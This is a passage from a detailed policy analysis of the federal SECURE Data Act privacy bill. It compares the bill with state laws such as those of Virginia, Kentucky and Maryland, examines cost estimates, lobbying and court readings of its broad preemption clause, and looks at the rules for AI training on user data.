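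The largest gap is that the bill does not require impact assessments. Kentucky requires a company to document one before it sells personal data, uses it for targeted advertising, processes sensitive data, carries out certain kinds of profiling or does anything else that poses a heightened risk. A pharmacy chain that wanted to sell shoppers' purchase histories would have to write down the benefits of the sale and the risks to customers, and the attorney general could ask to see the document. Under the bill, the chain would only need to disclose the sale and offer an opt-out. FPF found that, among the state laws, only those of Alabama, Iowa and Utah do not require impact assessments.

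The bill's opt-outs are also narrower. The U.S. House of Representatives text lets people opt out of automated profiling only for decisions that deny a health care service, a rental or lease of housing, or an employment opportunity. They could not opt out of an automated refusal of credit, although Crenshaw told Congress that the opt-out covers "lending, employment, and housing". Virginia's definition of a significant decision includes lending. The bill also exempts pseudonymous data from the opt-outs. FPF found that only Tennessee, Iowa, Florida and Alabama do the same. People in Virginia and Kentucky can still opt out of targeted ads based on that data.

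Virginia forbids processing personal data in violation of state or federal antidiscrimination law, while the bill's civil rights clause mentions only federal law. FPF notes that the FTC could not enforce this clause and would have to pass complaints to other agencies. Crenshaw's claim that the bill "mirrors" the state model is accurate for the list of consumer rights, but Virginia and Kentucky require more of companies.

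Virginia's privacy rules have also changed since 2021. Fitzgerald lists it among the states that now ban the sale of some kinds of sensitive data. The bill would allow such sales with consent.

### What differing laws cost

Crenshaw tells Congress that a patchwork of state laws could cost the economy $1 trillion, including $200 billion for small businesses, but he doesn't mention that these totals cover ten years. The figures come from *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022), a study for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors light regulation of technology.

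Castro and colleagues listed 15 kinds of privacy restriction that states had passed between 2003 and 2021, and scored each state on its own restrictions plus a weighted share of every other state's. They multiplied this score by each industry's reliance on data, measured by software spending per worker. They then used a regression on 3,984 observations to compare the result with industry earnings, rather than surveying companies about what they had spent. Each extra restriction was associated with a fall of about 0.39 percent in earnings.

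They next imagined that all 50 states would pass privacy laws over 15 years, the time states had taken to adopt data breach laws. They assigned each future law a strictness of 10, 4 or 2. In this scenario, laws passed by other states would cost businesses $98 billion a year by year five and $112 billion by year 15, or more than $1 trillion over a decade. Businesses with fewer than 50 workers would bear $20 billion to $23 billion of the annual cost. They estimated that share from payrolls and did not measure small companies' expenses.

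Castro and colleagues call the result a "rough cost projection", and it has several weaknesses:

- The regression controls for the year, the industry and the size of a state's economy, but not for other lasting differences between states. California's law accounts for ten restrictions, so anything else unusual about California's industries could affect the estimate.
- The study checks its figure of $46 billion a year for California against a 2019 estimate of $55 billion prepared for the state's attorney general. That estimate was for initial compliance, which companies pay mainly once. Agreement between a yearly cost and a one-time cost is not much of a confirmation.
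- In the formula, a law that copies Virginia's word for word adds as much cost as an equally strict law with entirely new definitions. The model therefore cannot separate the cost of differences between laws from the cost of having privacy laws at all.

The last weakness matters most for the bill, because a single standard would save companies only the cost of differences between state laws. They would still have to answer requests, secure data and obtain consent. Castro and colleagues wanted Congress to avoid data minimization rules and generally to let people opt out instead of making companies ask first, but the SECURE Data Act has a minimization rule and requires consent for sensitive data, so some of the costs they counted would remain. The supporters' two main arguments are also hard to reconcile, because if 20 states have nearly the same law, complying with the twentieth should cost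 much less than complying with the first.

Crenshaw's other figures do not measure the cost of differences between state laws either. He cites an estimate that California's new rules on cybersecurity, risk assessments and automated decisions will cost businesses $4.8 billion over ten years, or $16,377 a year for a small business. That is the cost of strict rules in one state, which a federal ceiling would save by removing the rules. He also reports that 65 percent of small businesses in a Chamber survey fear higher litigation and compliance costs from other states' privacy and AI laws, but the survey does not estimate those costs.

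Few blogs come close to the thresholds in Kentucky's privacy law. Centraleyes' *Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act* gives the usual threshold as the data of 100,000 consumers, about one resident in 46. A business with fewer is covered only if it handles the data of at least 25,000 and earns more than half its revenue from selling data. Some claims about small companies ignore such thresholds. For example, the Connected Commerce Council, which campaigns for small online businesses, warns that even a blog with a contact form may have to comply with several conflicting laws.

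### A small company in several states

Suppose a company in Louisville sells camping gear online and has annual revenue of $12 million. Its app and mailing list hold data on 110,000 people in Kentucky, 60,000 in Virginia, 40,000 in Ohio and 30,000 in Alabama. Kentucky's law applies to it, and Alabama's will from May 2027 because the threshold there is 25,000 people. Virginia's does not, and Ohio has no such law. Kentucky requires the company to assess its targeted advertising, but Alabama does not. The company could satisfy most of Alabama's rules by following Kentucky's for all its customers, though a lawyer would need to check the details.

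The SECURE Data Act would not apply to this company, because its revenue is below $25 million. If courts read the preemption clause literally, the Kentucky and Alabama laws would no longer apply either. The company would then save its whole compliance budget, but 110,000 Kentuckians would lose the right to make it delete their data. The saving would come from the exemption and have little to do with uniform rules.

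Uniformity matters more once the company grows. If it reaches $30 million in revenue and adds 120,000 customers in New Jersey, it will have to detect opt-out signals from New Jersey browsers, continue its Kentucky assessments and watch for amendments in each state. The bill would replace these tasks with one privacy notice and one procedure for requests. The company's customers in Ohio would gain enforceable rights for the first time. Those in Kentucky would keep similar rights but lose the assessments, and those in New Jersey could no longer rely on a browser setting to opt out. Supporters are right that a growing company would find this simpler, although that is partly because its duties would be weaker.

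### The lobbying behind the model

Opponents instead attribute the similarity of many state laws to industry lobbying. Fitzgerald told Congress that an industry lobbyist encouraged a Virginia lawmaker to introduce the bill that became law in 2021, and EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund say the lobbyist worked for Amazon. Both accounts rely on a November 2021 Reuters investigation, which drew on internal Amazon documents. They also cite a 2019 Politico article on how lobbyists rewrote the Washington proposal.

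The scorecard also gives evidence of the scale of the lobbying. The Markup identified 445 lobbyists and firms that represented large technology companies and their trade groups in 31 states that considered privacy bills in 2021 and 2022. Politico found that the State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose members include Amazon and Meta, had worked against strong bills or for weak ones in at least 32 states. Issue One's *Laboratories of Capture*, a study of seven states including Virginia and Washington, likewise concludes that the industry heavily shaped many of the laws.

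Whitney Westerfield, then a Republican state senator in Kentucky, sponsored a stronger bill that passed the state senate in 2023 but went no further. At a hearing in Vermont the next year, he said that the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, informed by companies such as Amazon and AT&T, had worked to stop it. Westerfield said everyone had told him to follow Virginia, but "no one could explain why Virginia was the model". Watts, who recommended Kentucky's law to Congress in June, heads the Kentucky Chamber.

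A lobbyist told Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator in Montana, that companies would find Connecticut's version too difficult and that he should use one closer to Virginia's. Zolnikov then heard the same lobbyist tell legislators in Maryland that the industry would be happy with Connecticut's version, and he strengthened his bill.

Opponents sometimes overstate what the documents establish. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund write in one place that companies such as Amazon drafted the model, but in another that lobbyists pushed Washington State to weaken an existing bill. The Record more cautiously describes Virginia's law as partly written by Amazon. A provision can also be sensible even if a lobbyist wrote it. Still, the evidence weakens the claim of a consensus, because if the same lobbyists offered similar text in state after state, the 20 laws are not independent judgments that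 the model works.

### Virginia's failing grade and the "weakest state law"

EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund gave Virginia's law an F, with 11 points out of 100. Kentucky's received 14, also an F, and Iowa's came last with 4. California's had the highest score, 69. The two groups published their criteria, which show what they value:

- 22 points for rulemaking powers and public enforcement, including the absence of a right to cure;
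- 14 for a private right of action;
- 14 for limits on how much data companies collect and keep;
- 12 for limits on using and disclosing data, and another 12 for impact assessments and control over profiling;
- 6 for the rights of access, correction and deletion.

The remaining 20 points cover definitions, security, discrimination, and manipulative design and marketing. The groups give no points for consent. A law could therefore give people every right that the Chamber praises and still fail. Virginia would still get an F by the groups' standard, with 11 points out of 86, even for someone who ignores the 14 points for private suits because they think only public agencies should enforce privacy law. Castro and colleagues, who count restrictions on business, put Virginia in their strictest category, along with California and Colorado. The advocacy groups instead score the law against the one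 they would like to see.

The scorecard predates the SECURE Data Act, but its criteria help test Fitzgerald's statement that the bill is "weaker than the weakest state law". The bill would earn a point for letting people correct their data, another for letting them delete data that a company obtained elsewhere, and two for the opt-out from profiling. Iowa's law offers none of these. It also gives companies 90 days to cure a violation, twice as long as the bill allows, and FPF notes that it has no data minimization rule. Utah's law also lacks a minimization rule and protection against discrimination. Overall, the bill is stronger than Iowa's law and probably stronger than Utah's, so Fitzgerald's statement is wrong.

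Some provisions of the bill are weaker than every state law, such as the rule on teenagers. According to Fitzgerald, all 22 state laws at the time let teenagers exercise their own privacy rights, while the bill reserves those rights to parents. Iowa's legislature can also improve its law next year, which it could not do under the bill, and a comparison of the texts would not show that difference. Still, Fitzgerald's more careful claim that the bill is weaker than "nearly every one" of the state laws fits the evidence much better than saying it is weaker than all of them.

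### Third Way's middle position

Some people outside both camps want a national standard, but not the one in this bill. *New Data Privacy Legislation is a Good Start* (Whittaker, 2026) gives the view of Third Way, a center-left think tank. Whittaker likes the bill's breadth, consumer rights, data broker registry and help for businesses, including a compliance guide for small companies. She also welcomes the study of a universal opt-out, although the Commerce Department would have three years to publish it and would not have to act on the result.

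Whittaker agrees with the Chamber that one standard should replace the state privacy laws, but she wants a narrower preemption clause so that the bill does not also displace laws on data breaches, children's privacy or health data. She would shorten the 45-day cure period, let courts review proposed cures, and allow immediate action against willful or egregious violations. She would also end the presumption of compliance for companies that join a code of conduct. She proposes these changes to strengthen enforcement without a private right of action, which already divides the parties.

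Her other changes would bring the bill closer to the stronger state laws. Companies would have to name the buyers of people's data, while the bill requires them to disclose only the categories of buyers. Consumers could keep using existing opt-out tools while the government studies a universal one. Teenagers would have more control over their own data. Whittaker warns that a parent could review and change a 16-year-old's information without the teenager's knowledge, but the bill's rule stops at 15.

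Most of these ideas are already law somewhere. Oregon and Minnesota let people ask for a list of the specific companies that received data. Texas requires companies to honor opt-out signals, and the Chamber counts the Texas law as part of the consensus. Congress could adopt both rules and still give businesses a single national standard.

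## The preemption clause and the state laws it could override

The number of state laws the SECURE Data Act would displace depends on section 15, a single sentence. It forbids states and their cities and counties to "prescribe, maintain, or enforce" any law, rule, requirement or other legally binding provision that "relates to the provisions of this Act".

Under the clause, a state legislature could not pass a new law on the subject or keep an old one, and an attorney general could not enforce one. The clause also binds the District of Columbia, the territories and federally recognized tribes. It probably extends to judge-made rules, such as the right to sue someone who intrudes on one's private affairs, because it covers any "other provision having the force and effect of law". The Airline Deregulation Act contains the same phrase, and the Supreme Court held in *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014)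 that it includes judge-made rules.

Section 15 has no exceptions, but two other passages in the U.S. House of Representatives text imply that some state privacy law will survive. Data brokers must list the security incidents they have reported to a state under "an applicable law", and the bill protects research that follows any applicable state "ethics or privacy law". Neither passage identifies the surviving laws. Brokers would start registering a year before preemption begins, so the first passage may be meant only for that short transition.

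The text also leaves unclear whether the preemption clause, section 15, overrides state laws on businesses too small for the bill to cover, such as the Louisville camping shop with $12 million in revenue. Kentucky could argue that the Act "shall apply" only to businesses above the thresholds in section 13, so section 15 cannot affect its power over smaller ones. But section 13 also exempts state governments from the Act. If being exempt from the Act meant being exempt from section 15, the preemption clause would bind no state. A court would need another basis for deciding whether a state law about small businesses "relates to" a bill that does not cover them.

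### How courts have read "relates to"

The Supreme Court has interpreted similar words mostly in disputes over employee benefits and transport. In *Shaw v. Delta Air Lines* (1983), employers challenged a New York law that forbade them to treat pregnancy differently from other conditions in their benefit plans. A federal statute preempted state laws that "relate to" such plans. The Court held that a law relates to a plan if it has "a connection with or reference to" it. New York's law met that test and was preempted to the extent that it banned what federal law then allowed. The Court added that a law with only a "tenuous, remote, or peripheral" effect on benefit plans might not be preempted.

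*Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) applied the same test to airlines. State attorneys general had written guidelines on fare advertising, and Texas threatened to enforce them through its general law on deceptive practices. The Court blocked Texas because federal law displaced state rules "related to" airline prices, routes and services, and it called the phrase "related to" "deliberately expansive". Texas's law did not mention airlines and remained valid for other businesses, so a state statute can remain in force but be unenforceable against a particular practice. The Court also said its reasoning would not protect airlines from state laws on gambling and prostitution.

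Justice Ginsburg's opinion in *Dan's City Used Cars, Inc. v. Pelkey* (2013) set a clearer limit. Robert Pelkey had sued a New Hampshire towing company that took his car from his landlord's parking lot and later disposed of it. A federal law displaced state rules "related to" a trucking company's prices, routes or services "with respect to the transportation of property". The Court let Pelkey's suit proceed and warned, in a passage SCOTUSblog quotes, that the breadth of "related to" "does not mean that the sky is the limit". According to Justia's summary of the case (2013), the Court reasoned that Pelkey's claims did not concern transportation because the towing had ended months before the conduct he complained of.

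Opponents of the bill tend to cite *Shaw* and *Morales* to show how broad the words are, and say less about their limit. The state attorneys general mention *Dan's City* only in a footnote, as another example of the broad test. But the case would help the states less than it helped Pelkey, because much of its reasoning rested on the qualifier "with respect to the transportation of property", which section 15 lacks.

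The states have also lost an advantage in close cases, which was the courts' presumption that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it made that purpose clear. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that this presumption no longer applies when a statute has an express preemption clause, according to *Federal Preemption* (2019), a primer by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service.

Section 15 also differs from the older clauses in what a state law must relate to in order to be preempted. The airline statute named prices, routes and services, while section 15 refers to "the provisions of this Act", which has 18 sections. Many of the disputes would depend on how broadly courts read that phrase. A company could argue that the definitions and exemptions are provisions too, so a state law about data the bill deliberately leaves out still relates to them. A state would reply that the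 Court rejected this kind of literal reading in *Dan's City*.

### Narrower wordings

Congress has other phrases to choose from, and courts have already settled much of their meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025) sets out the main ones:

- **"Covered by."** A federal law displaces a state law only if it "substantially subsume[s]" the same subject. In a 1993 case about a fatal collision at a railroad crossing, federal speed limits blocked the widow's claim that the train was going too fast. A federal manual on the design of warning signs did not block her claim that the crossing's warnings were inadequate.
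- **"With respect to."** The Fair Credit Reporting Act uses this phrase for certain subjects, including the duties of those who report debts to credit bureaus. Nevada makes debt collectors wait 60 days before they report a medical debt. A federal appeals court upheld the Nevada law because the federal act governs the accuracy of reports and not their timing.
- **"Inconsistent with."** Only a state law that clashes with the federal one gives way. The banking and medical privacy laws add that a stricter state law does not count as a clash.
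- **A savings clause.** Congress can combine any of these phrases with a list of state laws that survive, such as those on data breaches or employee records.

Congress could also leave the decision about preemption to an agency, or omit the preemption clause. Without a clause, courts would strike down only state laws that make it impossible to comply with both state and federal law, that obstruct the federal law's purpose, or that enter a field Congress has fully occupied.

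The earlier bipartisan bills paired "covered by" with long lists of exceptions, but some privacy groups still objected. In a coalition letter about the 2024 bill, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and other organizations warned that the clause's effect could still be "sweeping" and asked for a national baseline instead (EFF, 2024). A narrower clause would therefore reduce the opposition but not end it.

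### The clause applied to four laws

All 50 states require companies to tell people when a data breach exposes their information. Florida gives companies 30 days and Delaware gives them 60. The bill has no such requirement. A "covered by" clause would leave Florida's law in place, but under section 15 a company could argue that the law is preempted because breach notice is connected with data security. Data security is the subject of section 4, which rewards companies for having a program for "responding to, and recovering from" security events.

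Florida could answer that section 4 covers the safeguards a company maintains, while its own law requires companies to notify people when those safeguards fail. It could also cite the passage about brokers that report incidents to states. Florida has the better argument, because otherwise Congress would have abolished breach notices in 50 states without mentioning them. But the question would probably go to court. A 2019 draft bill that would have overridden state laws "related to" data privacy or security expressly exempted breach notification laws, and a judge might ask why this bill does not.

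The bill is more likely to block lawsuits for money after a breach. The law firm Paul, Weiss advises in *The SECURE Data Act* that the bill may override many such claims under state statutes and common law. Customers who sue usually allege that the company's security was poor, and section 4 would set the standard for security. The bill would probably override the part of California's law that lets people sue after certain breaches, even if the state could still require companies to send notices.

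Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written permission before it collects someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan. The SECURE Data Act also requires consent for biometric data. It would therefore probably override the Illinois law for a gym that scans its members' fingerprints, and might do so even under the wording "covered by". Lawyers have been more cautious. Finnegan, a law firm, writes that the clause "may affect" the Illinois law, and Zweifel-Keegan and Botero expect it to displace "possibly some sectoral state laws".

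The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) might still protect workers if the SECURE Data Act passes. *The Legal Landscape of BIPA Preemption* (2024), a law review article on earlier federal challenges to the Illinois law, describes a hypothetical high school student whose fingerprint leaks from the time clock at the pizza parlor where he works.

The bill does not treat the student as a consumer while he is at work, and it exempts data about employees. The student would argue that Illinois is regulating something the bill does not cover, and the pizza parlor would argue that the exemption is itself a provision of the Act. The student's argument is stronger, because nearly every right in the bill belongs to a "consumer", but he would probably have to win it in court.

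The bill's definition of biometric data leaves out face scans made from photographs. Illinois protects these scans, but a court would probably find that its rule relates to the bill's definition and is therefore preempted. Illinois residents would then have no state or federal protection for these scans.

New Jersey passed Daniel's Law in 2020, after a gunman killed Daniel Anderl, the son of federal judge Esther Salas, at her home. The law lets judges, prosecutors and police officers tell a business in writing to stop publishing their home address, which it must do within ten business days. The law also makes government offices remove these addresses from the records they publish, and that requirement would probably survive because the bill does not regulate government bodies.

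The duty on businesses is the hardest of the four cases to predict. A people-search website would point out that the bill has its own deletion right and its own rules for data brokers. New Jersey could reply that an address copied from a property deed is "publicly available information", which the bill excludes from personal data. The website could answer that this exclusion shows Congress chose to leave public records unrestricted. If the website won, a New Jersey police officer could not use either law to get her address taken down, because the federal deletion right does not cover public records. A separate 2022 federal statute protects federal judges, but not state judges or the police.

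California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act applies to online services that minors are likely to use. It requires them to assess the risks of their data practices and to give minors strong privacy settings by default. As of August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, a federal court had blocked the law while a constitutional challenge continued. If the law survives, section 15 would probably preempt its data rules, because the bill has its own rules for everyone under 16.

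COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, would not protect these state laws from preemption. COPPA itself displaces only inconsistent state laws. Section 14 of the bill preserves companies' obligations under COPPA but not the state laws that COPPA leaves in place.

Design rules that do not depend on personal data have a better chance of surviving preemption. A state that required apps to turn off notifications overnight for all minors would be regulating the product rather than the data. The same distinction could matter in lawsuits. Fitzgerald told Congress about a Kentucky school district that had just settled with Meta, Snap, YouTube and TikTok for $27 million over designs it called addictive. Many of the district's claims concerned personalized feeds and cited the companies' privacy policies, and she expects defendants in similar cases to argue that section 15 bars such claims. Defendants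 would have a weaker argument against a complaint about endless scrolling.

### EPIC's list of threatened laws

Fitzgerald attached to her testimony a list of state laws under 20 headings. The list is headed "State laws that would be preempted", but she wrote more accurately in the testimony that the bill "could" preempt them. The table applies the same reasoning to a selection from the list.

| Laws on the list | Connection with the bill | Probable result |
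|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive privacy laws in 22 states | Same rights and duties | Fall |
| Data broker registries | The bill creates its own | Fall |
| Health and genetic privacy laws | Consent for sensitive data | Mostly fall |
| Security laws in at least 25 states | Section 4 sets a security standard | Fall |
| Deceptive-practices laws | Privacy notices and disclosures | Fall for some privacy claims, survive otherwise |
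| Wiretapping laws | Data collection by websites | Litigated for websites, survive otherwise |
| Robocall laws | Phone numbers are personal data | Mostly survive |
| Age checks on pornography sites | Little | Mostly survive |
| Intimate-image and hacking laws | Almost none | Survive |

The intimate-image laws are the least convincing example of state laws the bill could override. The bill covers businesses with data on 200,000 people, not a man who posts intimate photographs of a former partner, and section 11 excludes any "purely personal or household activity" from its requirements. Any link between such a crime and the bill is as remote as the link between gambling laws and airline fares in *Morales*.

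A simple list of preempted laws can mislead because the bill could override a state wiretapping law in some cases but not others. A state could still prosecute someone who secretly recorded a neighbor's calls. But a retailer sued under the same statute for using cookies could argue that the bill preempts the suit because the case is about collecting personal data, which the bill regulates. Supporters who complain about thousands of such suits would welcome a ruling that they are preempted. Section 15 would not affect claims under the federal wiretapping statute.

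Excluding state rules on automated decisions, such as Colorado's AI law, EPIC's list has 19 headings. The clause would probably override about seven of them in whole or large part, and five would mostly survive. The outcome for the other seven, which include breach notification and civil rights laws, would depend on the case. EPIC is right that the clause reaches far beyond the comprehensive privacy laws. FPF, which takes no side on the bill, also says the clause could displace biometric, health, children's and data broker laws. But EPIC's list presents laws as overridden even where a company's lawyers could only argue that they are.

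### Federal protections

EPIC also says the bill eliminates three federal protections. It is right about the Video Privacy Protection Act, which section 14 repeals outright.

The second is section 202(a) of the Communications Act, which forbids telephone companies to discriminate unreasonably among customers. Section 14 of the bill would override the Communications Act only for the "collection, use, processing, transferring, or security of personal data". A telephone company that charged one town more than another for no good reason would still break the law, though it might have a defense if it had set prices using data about individual customers.

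The third is a provision of the 2021 infrastructure law that directs the Federal Communications Commission to prevent discrimination in access to broadband. It is not part of the Communications Act, and section 14 does not mention it, so the claim that the bill eliminates it appears to be wrong.

EPIC's list omits a more certain loss. Section 14 would end the Communications Act's general requirement that telephone, cable and satellite companies get customers' consent before disclosing certain information about them. A telephone company could then sell records of whom a customer called unless the customer opted out, because the bill does not treat those records in themselves as sensitive data. Section 14 could also weaken federal limits on robocalls, because those limits are part of the Communications Act and telemarketers use personal data whenever they dial someone's number. The sponsors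 probably didn't intend this, but the wording allows that reading.

### Floors and ceilings

Opponents want the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, as some existing privacy laws do. HIPAA, the medical privacy law, leaves a state law in place if it is "more stringent". Texas used that freedom to regulate almost anyone who comes into possession of protected health information, not only the providers and insurers that HIPAA covers. After Congress passed the banking privacy law in 1999, which only lets customers opt out of having their data shared with other companies, California and Vermont required banks to get permission first. EFF, like Pallone, objects that a federal maximum would also prevent states from responding to future threats.

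Fitzgerald goes further and says that federal privacy laws "all" let states exceed them. She includes the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but Congress amended that act in 1996 to override state rules on several subjects, partly to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Preemption in US Federal Privacy Laws* adds that even where states may go beyond the act, they must use its definition of a "firm offer of credit or insurance". Federal privacy laws usually let states add stronger protections, but Congress has made exceptions.

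Supporters reply that a floor would leave the differences between states in place. If Congress required parental consent for users under 13, and one state raised the age to 16 and another to 18, an app would need three procedures, just as it would without a federal law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has told Congress that small businesses might find it "potentially impossible" to comply with a patchwork of state laws. Like the Chamber, ITIF's *State Privacy Laws Show the SECURE Data Act's Merits and Political Appeal* says the bill reflects a consensus among the states.

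Fitzgerald answers that a high enough federal floor would produce most of the uniformity by itself. If the federal rules were stricter than existing state laws, a company that followed them would already satisfy the states, and legislatures would have little reason to add more until technology changed. This is plausible for a strong law, but it would not work for the SECURE Data Act. Many state laws already in force are stricter than the bill, so if it were only a floor, companies would still have to follow nearly all of them.

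A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, wouldn't prevent litigation either. Courts have disagreed for years about whether parents can sue under state law over conduct that also violates COPPA, which only the FTC and state attorneys general can enforce. The federal appeals court for the western states allows these suits, while some trial courts elsewhere have held that they are "inconsistent" with COPPA. The SECURE Data Act would raise a similar problem if it were a floor. It lets only parents exercise a 15-year-old's rights, while state laws let the 15-year-old exercise them, and a judge would have to decide whether the state rule is stricter or merely different.

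The case for uniformity is strongest where the bill sets its own rule. Companies benefit, for example, when one deletion procedure replaces 22. Displacing state breach-notice laws or an Illinois worker's control over his fingerprint is much harder to justify, because the bill puts nothing in their place. Belfer Center's *Preemption in Federal Data Security and Privacy Legislation* recommends a similar compromise, with uniform federal rules on the subjects Congress covers and exceptions for traditional areas of state law. A "covered by" clause with a short list of exceptions would achieve this. Companies would still avoid most of the differences they complain about, and courts would have fewer laws to sort out one at a time.

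## Maryland's limits on collecting and selling personal data

Maryland's privacy law uses many of the same terms as the SECURE Data Act but restricts companies far more, and the bill's preemption clause would almost certainly override it. Governor Wes Moore, a Democrat, signed the Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* in May 2024. Under *§14–4702*, the law covers businesses with data on at least 35,000 consumers, or 10,000 if they earn more than a fifth of their revenue from selling data. The federal bill exempts nonprofits, but they must comply with Maryland's law, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's public guide, *Data Privacy in Maryland*.

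### What each rule limits

In Maryland, a company may collect only the personal data that is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide or maintain a specific product the consumer has requested. This wording, reproduced from the state code by the legal website Counsel Stack, comes from the 2022 federal privacy bill. Companies may collect, use or share sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and they may not sell it at all. A consumer's consent does not lift any of these limits.

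Section 3(a) of the bill instead limits collection to what the company's disclosed purposes require, even if those purposes are unrelated to what the customer wanted. Section 3(b) also allows further uses that are reasonably necessary for a disclosed purpose or "compatible" with it, a word the bill does not define. Any other use needs consent. FPF notes that most state laws take the same approach.

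The bill and Maryland's law are much closer on later uses of ordinary data. Under both, a company that has lawfully collected such data may use it for purposes compatible with those it has disclosed. The state attorneys general criticized the bill for limiting only collection, but Maryland's rule for ordinary data also limits only collection. They also wrote that many state laws tie the use of data to people's reasonable expectations and to the product they requested, but they cited only California's and Maryland's.

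### A sports app under both laws

Suppose a company runs a scheduling app like the ones Fitzgerald has to download for her son's soccer teams. The company has 400,000 users, 40,000 of them in Maryland, and $30 million in revenue, so it meets the thresholds of both laws. It wants to collect location data from parents' phones, sell it, and train an AI model on what users put into the app.

| What the company wants to do | SECURE Data Act | Maryland |
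|---|---|---|
| Use a parent's email address to send schedules | Allowed if disclosed | Allowed |
| Use precise location for directions to a field | Needs consent | Allowed if strictly necessary |
| Record precise location all day | Needs consent | Forbidden |
| Sell precise location | Needs consent | Forbidden |
| Train AI on ordinary messages between parents | Allowed if disclosed | Unclear, even if disclosed |
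| Train AI on precise location | Needs consent, unless it is "internal research" | Forbidden |

Maryland's law and the bill both treat precise location as sensitive. In Maryland, the company could use a parent's location while she was following directions to a field, but it could not track her for the rest of the day, because the schedule works without that. It probably could not use her location to send weather alerts either, since the field's address would be enough. Under the bill, it could track her all day if it disclosed a purpose that needed the data and she agreed.

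The bill would also let the company sell her location history with her consent. The company would have to disclose the sale conspicuously, and she could opt out later. Section 3(d) forbids companies to deny service to people for using a right under section 2, so the company could not remove her from the app for opting out. On data sales, the bill therefore protects people better than Fitzgerald suggested with her soccer app example.

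It is less clear what happens to a parent who never consents. The consent rule is in section 2, but under a separate heading from the list of rights, so the company could argue that refusing consent is not exercising a right. She could reply that the bill's definition requires consent to be "freely given", and that hers is not if she can't see when her son plays without agreeing.

In Maryland, a company cannot sell a person's sensitive data, even with her consent. The ban also covers swaps, such as trading her location data for another company's free software. The company can still sell ordinary data, such as her email address, unless she opts out, but it cannot collect extra information just to sell it.

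### Training an AI model on user data

Under the bill, the company could usually collect ordinary data for AI training if its privacy notice named that purpose. Section 3(a) would limit collection to what is reasonably necessary for training, but this would exclude little because more data often improves a model. The company could, for instance, record how long each parent spends on every screen. Maryland would forbid this because the schedule does not depend on it.

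The parent would have no right to opt out of the training because none of the bill's opt-outs covers it, so Fitzgerald is right that the bill would not help her here.

If the notice mentioned only scheduling, the company would have to get consent or argue that AI training is compatible with scheduling. A general reference in the notice to improving its services would make that argument easier.

Section 2(b) requires consent for sensitive data even if the notice names AI training. Messages in a sports app would include sensitive data. For example, a parent who writes that her family cannot play on Saturday because of synagogue has disclosed a religious belief. The company would have to filter out such messages or get consent to use them.

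The exception for internal research in section 11 of the U.S. House text could remove even that requirement. If training a model counts as internal research, the company could use messages about religion, and even location histories, without asking anyone. It could not use the exception to give the data to another AI company, because the exception does not mention disclosure.

The bill defines neither "internal" nor "research". A company would argue that building a model in its own offices fits the ordinary meaning of both words. An enforcer would answer that training a commercial product is manufacturing rather than research, and that Congress would not have written a consent rule for sensitive data only to cancel it in one line. The enforcer's reading fits the bill as a whole better, but the company's is closer to the literal text. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence on AI training.

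The exceptions in Maryland's law include product recalls, technical repairs and internal operations that customers would reasonably expect, but not general internal research. A company that relies on an exception must prove that it applies and that the company's use of the data is necessary and proportionate. Section 11 of the SECURE Data Act has no such conditions.

Even so, Maryland does not clearly forbid AI training on ordinary data. The company may collect parents' messages because it needs them to run the app, and if its notice discloses AI training, the compatibility test seems to let it reuse them without consent. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General might disagree. Its guide bases "reasonably necessary" on how a reasonable consumer expects a company to use the data, and few parents expect a company to train an AI model on a soccer schedule.

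The answer is much clearer for sensitive data, which in Maryland includes all data about a child under 13 if the company knows or has reason to know the child's age. The company could not train an AI model on an eight-year-old's team record, because it doesn't need the model to tell people when a match starts.

### Connecticut's "exploitable standard"

Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, has criticized a rule with almost the same wording as section 3(a). Tong called it an "exploitable standard" in his report on enforcement in 2024, which Fitzgerald quoted to Congress. He wrote that a business could collect data it did not need and justify this by declaring the data necessary for some purpose in a long and confusing privacy notice. He asked the legislature to adopt Maryland's rule.

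Tong's office had been enforcing the rule, and he published the report a year before Joyce introduced the bill, so he did not write it as part of this dispute, though he later signed the letter against the bill. But the passage describes what companies can do. It gives no count of companies that have exploited the rule and identifies no case that his office had to drop because of it.

The disclosure rule does limit companies somewhat. If the soccer app disclosed only scheduling, it could not copy a parent's whole contact list. The bill also requires a "clear, and meaningful" notice of each purpose, so a vague mention of business needs might not be enough. But under both requirements, a company that plainly listed AI training and data sales among its purposes could still collect data for them. Tong's criticism is therefore correct about unnecessary collection that companies openly disclose,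 and the bill would extend that weakness nationwide.

### Maryland's law in practice

It is too early to know whether companies collect less data under Maryland's rule. The law took effect on October 1, 2025, but does not apply to data processing before April 1, 2026, according to *Three Compliance Curve Balls to Watch Under Maryland’s Comprehensive Privacy Law (MODPA)*, advice to businesses from the law firm Kelley Drye. Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* (2025) gave April 1 as the start of enforcement. For violations up to April 1, 2027, the attorney general may offer a company at least 60 days to fix the problem.

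Maryland gave its attorney general's office no new staff or money to enforce the law, according to the office's *OAG Privacy Legislation Enforcement Status Report* (2025), which it sent to legislators a month before the law took effect. The office had asked for four more people, the minimum it thought necessary for meaningful enforcement. It had no technologists and only one lawyer with the right expertise, who could work on privacy only part of the time. Connecticut, a smaller state, had six lawyers and a technical expert in its privacy unit.

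The Maryland Office of the Attorney General expected to carry out few or no investigations on its own initiative. That is a serious problem for a data minimization rule, because people know when a company ignores a deletion request but usually cannot see what an app collects in the background. The office told legislators that violations of the rule often produce no complaints and that finding them takes technical skill. The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, or $25,000 for repeated ones, but these will deter few companies if nobody checks for violations.

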